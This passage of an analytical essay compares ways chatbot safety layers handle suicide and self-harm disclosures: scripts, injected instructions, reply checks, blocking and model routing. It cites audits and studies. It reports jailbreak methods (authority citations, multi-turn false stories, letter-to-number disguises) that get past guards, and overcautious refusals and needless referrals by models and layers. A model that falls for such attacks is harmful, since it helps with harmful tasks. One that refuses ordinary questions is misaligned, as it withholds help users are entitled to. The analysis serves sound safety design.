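A better trigger would help, but for half of the flagged people to be in crisis at this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% with no loss of hits. Raising the threshold can't achieve this, because it changes the criterion c but doesn't change d′.

### How accurate real triggers are

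In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the filter flagged 99.0% of the crises and 0.8% of the other messages. At the same rates, if 2% of real messages were crises, 71.6% of the flagged messages would be crises. If 0.1% were crises, as assumed here, the figure would be about 11%.

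On 794 messages about mental health from an NVIDIA dataset, the filter still caught 98.2% of crises, but its false alarm rate rose to 14.1%. At that rate, if 0.1% of messages were crises, fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages would be genuine. The harmless messages in Verily's own set were about matters like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis. The results for OpenAI's moderation model differed even more between the two sets. It caught 41.9% of crises in Verily's set, which included types it wasn't built to detect, and 88.2% in NVIDIA's, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.1%. An operator therefore has to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate on its own traffic instead of relying on a vendor's test.

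*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations from a live product, the mental health chatbot Ash. Its maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six researchers. Ash's model is trained to give crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the model's replies. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

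For the audit, a language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations it flagged that the live classifier had not, and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80. In 77 of these, the model in the conversation had given crisis resources without any help from the safety layer.

The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the 536 genuine cases the judge found. Stamatis and colleagues don't report the classifier's false alarm rate. They do report a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0.8% for the judge, based on clinicians' blind review of 600 random conversations. Only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the judge's true hit rate could be as low as 54%. Despite the low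 false alarm rate, five of the eleven conversations the judge flagged in that sample were false alarms.

A model can catch what a classifier misses. One user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the model understood them and gave crisis resources.

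All these users had agreed to share their data for research. Ash's developers trained it for this work, so a general-purpose assistant may do worse. The result is still a rare measurement of how often a model offers a helpline without any intervention, and the choice depends on that rate.

### The chance that a helpline appears

Let h be the trigger's hit rate, a the model's adherence to an instruction to give a helpline, and b the rate at which the model gives one unprompted. If every script contains a helpline, the chance that a person in crisis sees one is

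$$P_{\text{script}} = h + (1-h)\,b$$

$$P_{\text{inject}} = h\,a + (1-h)\,b$$

With h = 0.95, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the script gives 0.98 and the injected instruction gives 0.885. The gap is h(1 − a), or 95 people in every 1,000, and it closes only as adherence (a) approaches 100%.

A stronger model changes the comparison. The second column below shows this case, with b taken from the 77 out of 80 in the Ash audit and an assumed adherence of 98%.

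| People in 1,000 crises who see a helpline | b = 0.6, a = 0.9 | b = 0.96, a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 600 | 960 |
| Injected instruction | 885 | 979 |
| Script | 980 | 998 |

With the weaker model, a script shows the number to 380 people who wouldn't otherwise have seen it, but 9,990 people who were in no danger lose their answers, or about 26 for each additional person reached. With the stronger model, the script reaches only 38 more people, and about 263 people lose their answers for each one. The case for a script is therefore weakest where the model already responds well.

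An instruction can also do harm. If a model offers a helpline 96% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time with one, perhaps because the instruction sets so many other requirements that the model drops this one, the operator would do better without the instruction. Measuring only adherence would not reveal this, so the operator also has to test the same conversations with no instruction.

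These figures are based on whether a helpline appeared on the screen, which is a poor measure of help. In one of Ash's three failures, the model calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues rightly counted this as a failure, since the user might have needed a helpline number an hour later, but most people would prefer that conversation to a reply containing only the correct number.

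### Checking the reply and adding what is missing

An operator can combine the two methods by injecting an instruction, letting the model write, and then having software add the helpline if the reply lacks one. If this check repairs a share k of the replies that lack a number, then

$$P_{\text{check}} = h\,[a + (1-a)\,k] + (1-h)\,b$$

With k = 1 this equals the script's 0.98, and the user still gets a personal reply.

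*Crisis Safety* (2026), a small developer's internal note about a chatbot for grieving visitors to church and funeral home websites, explains why the developer wanted such a check. In one test, a person whose husband had died two weeks earlier said they wanted to be with him. The model sometimes replied with sympathy but no crisis line number. The keyword rules also missed the message, and the other protections depended on those rules.

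The developer proposed code to add a safety paragraph when the rules had matched and the reply had no hotline. This would raise adherence but not the hit rate, so the test would keep failing until someone also extended the rules. The code would also insert the paragraph at the start of the reply after the model had finished writing. In a chat that streams its text, the user would have read most of the reply by then, so the paragraph would have to go at the end. The developer had released neither change when the note appeared.

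The same product does use a script when the call to the model fails and a recent message matched the crisis rules. The software then shows a warm message with the 988 number instead of an error. A script has no disadvantage here, because there is no reply to discard.

A check that looks only for the helpline would also flag correct replies to false alarms, because they don't contain one. Suppose the model recognises 95% of the 9,990 false alarms and answers them normally. The check would then add a helpline to about 9,490 good replies to repair 95 bad ones. A novelist would get help with each death scene, followed by a crisis number. This is better than getting no help with the scene, but it overrides the model's correct judgement that no helpline was needed.

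The check can instead run a second test of whether the user seems to be at risk, and add the number only if so. If this second test has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the check repairs 90 of the 95 bad replies and alters 949 good ones. The real result would probably be worse, since the second classifier is likely to misclassify the same messages as the first.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a more elaborate check. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology set four rules for replies, one of which requires a crisis resource when the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers fifteen factual questions about each message and reply. For the sixteenth question, a text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Fixed rules then determine whether to leave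 the reply alone, append a line of referral, or replace the reply.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the rules and asked it to judge replies directly. Of 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, it flagged 55 as missing a crisis resource. When asked only whether a recognised resource was present, the same model answered yes for 54 of those 55. Operators should therefore check for the number with a text search, which takes almost no compute and can't make this mistake.

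Deciding whether a reply needs a number was much harder. Of 81 cases where the clinicians saw no violation of the crisis rule, the layer reported a violation in 39 and the judge in 23. On 500 borderline health prompts, which another team designed to expose needless refusals, the layer passed only 56 replies unchanged, appended a referral to 364, and replaced 80.

Nearly all of the referrals (359) occurred because the layer assumed the worst when it couldn't tell how distressed or impaired the user was. If it had treated unknown facts as absent, it would have replaced 24 replies instead of 80. Sending every uncertain case to a human reviewer would have sent 431 of the 500. When the researchers showed the clinicians the downsides of this cautious policy, the clinicians chose to keep it. Lyu and colleagues say the layer isn't ready for users, and they haven't tested the wording of the referral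 line or the replacement messages.

### Blocking the clear cases and informing the rest

Another way to combine the methods is to block when the danger is plain and inject when it isn't. In their work on Safety Context Injection, whose risk reports came up earlier as a source of delay, Xu and colleagues defined the rule as

$$y' = \begin{cases} y_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if the guard finds a clear violation} \\ M(R + x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

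where R is a report on the risk that the layer places before the user's message x. In the cheaper version, a guard model labels the message as safe, unsafe or controversial. The layer refuses unsafe requests and passes the label on with the others. In the second version, an agent investigates with several tools before it writes its report.

The researchers tested both versions on harmful requests disguised by five kinds of attack. One attack, which uses citations to make a request look authoritative, succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 in 75% of attempts without the layer, 14% with the cheaper version and 3% with the agent. An attack that spreads a false story over several turns was harder to stop. Its success rate against Qwen3-Thinking fell from 100% to 69% with the cheaper version, and to 54% or 50% with the agent, depending on the model behind it.

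It's unclear how much of this was due to the injected reports. If the guard blocks a share β of attacks and the rest succeed at a rate s, the overall success rate is (1 − β)s. The drop from 75% to 14% could come entirely from the guard, if it blocked 81% of attacks at random, or entirely from the report, if the guard blocked none. The other measure, a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, has the same problem because every blocked request automatically gets a 1.

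An experiment could separate the effects of blocking and reports by running the same attacks with neither, with each alone, and with both. It would also need harmless requests, because both of Xu and colleagues' test sets contain only harmful ones, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

Their case study shows another risk, which is that a "safe" label gives a model no reason to re-examine a request. A user asked for help with an "educational framework" about identity theft. The cheaper guard labelled the request safe, the layer passed this label on, and the model praised the framework and offered suggestions. When the agent instead flagged the same request as suspicious, the model was careful. The case doesn't prove that the first label made the model's answer worse, since the study doesn't show how it answered without a report.

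Khan and colleagues measured this risk more directly in Enmo Safety. Their layer adds guidance when it finds suspicious patterns, marks text from documents as untrusted, and replaces step-by-step answers to requests it scored as high-risk. They tested six models on 225 attacks and 75 harmless requests, with one run for each model and version of the layer.

The share of unsafe replies fell significantly on the two models that had done worst without the layer, from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B. The four stronger models showed no significant change. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran eighteen such comparisons without correcting for their number, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. But the pattern is plausible and fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a layer improves a good model less.

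The triggered guidance may have contributed little, since models handled flagged attacks no more safely than those the rules missed. Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the standing safety prompt and the marking of untrusted text. This isn't a controlled comparison, however, because flagged and unflagged attacks differ in content. The keyword search was also a weak trigger. It flagged 38.7% of attacks in plain text and 0.4% after simple disguises, such as replacing letters with numbers.

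Some of the layer's text was meant to prevent needless refusals. When the rules found nothing, the layer added a message that it had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. But the rules, which searched for keywords, recognised only 4 of 25 harmful tasks that involved tools, and any attack they missed reached the model with this message attached. When the researchers disguised the attacks by replacing letters with numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful tool tasks with the layer and none without it. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the figures were 28% and 12%.

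Rewording the clause so that it no longer implied the request was safe reduced the two rates to 0% and 8%. But removing or rewording the clause also increased refusals of harmless tool tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points across four models. Each group had 25 tasks, so a single task changes a rate by four points and the exact sizes mean little.

A crisis layer should therefore never tell the model that screening found no sign of risk. If a user writes "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared" and the classifier misses it, the model might still respond with concern, but such a note could prevent that. The earlier example instruction also contains a permission, since it lets the model continue as usual with fiction. This permission carries less risk because the model receives it only after the trigger has fired, along with the reason for concern, but an operator should test it on conversations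 in which a user calls a real plan a story.

Instructions also don't transfer reliably between models. An early version of Enmo Safety, tuned to make Claude Haiku 4.5 refuse fewer harmless tasks, was tested unchanged on GPT-5.3-Codex. That model already refused no harmless requests, so the instruction's permissions could not reduce unnecessary refusals. The model's rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

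### Moving the conversation to another model

The safety layer can also hand a flagged conversation to a different model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in some cases. If M′ is the second model, the user sees

$$\text{Route}(x) = \begin{cases} M'(r + x) & \text{if the trigger fires} \\ M(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with or without an added instruction r. This makes sense when the everyday model is cheap and follows instructions poorly. If the second model's adherence is 98% instead of 90%, the chance of a helpline in the first example rises from 0.885 to 0.961. The trigger fires on about 1.1% of messages, so even a model that costs ten times as much would raise the total bill by only about 10%.

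False alarms also do less damage with an injected instruction than with a scripted reply. The novelist still gets help with the chapter, possibly better help, though the style of the prose may change halfway through.

The second model has to continue a conversation it didn't write, and some models do this badly. Claude Opus 4.1, which did well on single messages, responded appropriately in only 36% of Anthropic's prefilled conversations. An operator should choose the second model based on how well it does in tests like this one. The second model also has no cached results for the conversation, so its reply takes longer.

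As with a crisis instruction, the operator has to decide when to end the switch to the second model. If the layer switches back as soon as a message looks harmless, the weaker model will have to answer messages like "I already called them". Keeping the second model for the rest of the conversation avoids this and costs little, because few conversations are affected.

### Which moments favour which method

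Fixed text is best when the exact words matter, as with a phone number or a regulator's prescribed statement. A model may fail to repeat the words it was given, but software can print them every time. The software can append them to the model's reply or show them in a notice, without replacing the rest of the reply.

Irreversible actions call for a block in the software. Suppose the assistant can also shop online, and after the disclosure the user asks it to order something they could use to hurt themselves. An instruction not to place the order would fail one time in fifty if the model followed it 98% of the time. The application can block the purchase whatever the model writes, and the model can then explain why and keep talking with the user. A false alarm does little harm because the user can place the order later.

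An injected instruction works better than a script when distress is ambiguous, because the model can ask what the person means. Someone who writes that they can't do this any more may be talking about a job, a marriage or their life, and a script would have to assume one of these. The same is true when someone refers to the past. Stamatis and colleagues designed Ash so that the banner can appear while the model carries on an ordinary conversation about, for example, a suicide attempt years ago.

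For fiction and for questions about someone else, a separate notice or no intervention is generally better. Anthropic says in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm that its detection also aims to recognise users who want to help someone else in distress. A person who asks what to say to a suicidal brother urgently needs an answer, and a script would replace it with advice to call a helpline about themselves. A banner alongside the answer would give them a number they can pass on.

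Guaranteed text is most justified when a user explicitly states intent. Explicit statements are easier to detect than hints, so fewer of the flags will be false alarms. Omitting a phone number could also matter more in these cases. An operator can set two thresholds on the same classifier, injecting an instruction at the lower one and adding a fixed notice at the higher one. Even at the higher threshold, there is seldom a reason to discard the model's reply unless a check has found something wrong with it.

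### What California law requires

The law requires some operators to show a referral. California's SB 243 bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

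This provision doesn't specify whether to use a script or an instruction, and it sets no minimum hit rate. A script or a separate notice most clearly fits the word "notification". It is less clear whether a phone number in a paragraph the model wrote would count, and an operator who relied on that would have to show that the number had appeared. A notice alone may not be enough, because the protocol also has to prevent harmful content, and a banner doesn't stop the model from encouraging suicide in the reply beside it.

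The same law requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break every three hours during long sessions. Both duties suit fixed text, and the application can time the reminders reliably, which a model can't do.

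From 1 July 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notifications they issued and describe their protocols. In the example of a million messages, an operator with a script would report 10,940 notifications, of which 950 went to people in crisis. A worse trigger with more false alarms would produce a larger number. Operators who use a script or a banner can also count notifications easily because the software logs each one, while those who inject instructions have to search the replies. That could push operators towards fixed text for reasons unrelated to users.

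### The case against each choice

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) argues that guards which judge only the user's message refuse too much, because they ignore whether the model would have responded safely. Li and Zhan propose a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its reply will be harmful. The argument also applies to crisis scripts. If the model gives a helpline unprompted in 60% of 950 detected crises, a script that replaces every reply discards about 570 that already included a helpline.

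But Li and Zhan studied models that take images and text, and counted refusals and warnings as safe. In a crisis, a refusal isn't good enough, so a model that avoids harm won't necessarily give a useful reply. An operator with no evidence of how its model responds to disclosures has a fair reason to prefer a script until it gets that evidence.

The main objection to injected instructions is that they have been shown to be reliable only for the model and wording that were tested. If the provider updates the model or the operator switches to a cheaper one, earlier measurements of adherence no longer apply. Testing again takes time and people who can judge the replies. A script needs only an occasional check that its trigger and the phone number it gives still work. A small charity with a part-time developer may choose a script for this reason, even if a well-tested instruction would serve users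 better.

Combining the methods creates more places for a small change to go wrong. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and reworded the questions to the model, the share of borderline replies that the layer replaced rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The new rules accounted for little of the increase. Most of it came from a narrower definition of acute distress, which led the model to answer "undetermined" where it had previously answered no, and the cautious policy then blocked the replies in those cases. The researchers could trace the cause because their system records which facts and rules led to each decision. Without such records, an operator would see that the layer was replacing more replies but not why.

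An operator might also conclude from the Ash audit that money is better spent on training the model than on the safety layer around it. A company that trains its own model can do this, but most operators rent one. Training can also make a model too cautious. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's model without its safety layer on suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as requests for statistics. It answered them directly about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. Withholding a direct answer may be a sensible way for a therapy app to find out why someone is asking. In a general-purpose assistant it would frustrate students and journalists, and nobody could correct the model's caution by adjusting a threshold.
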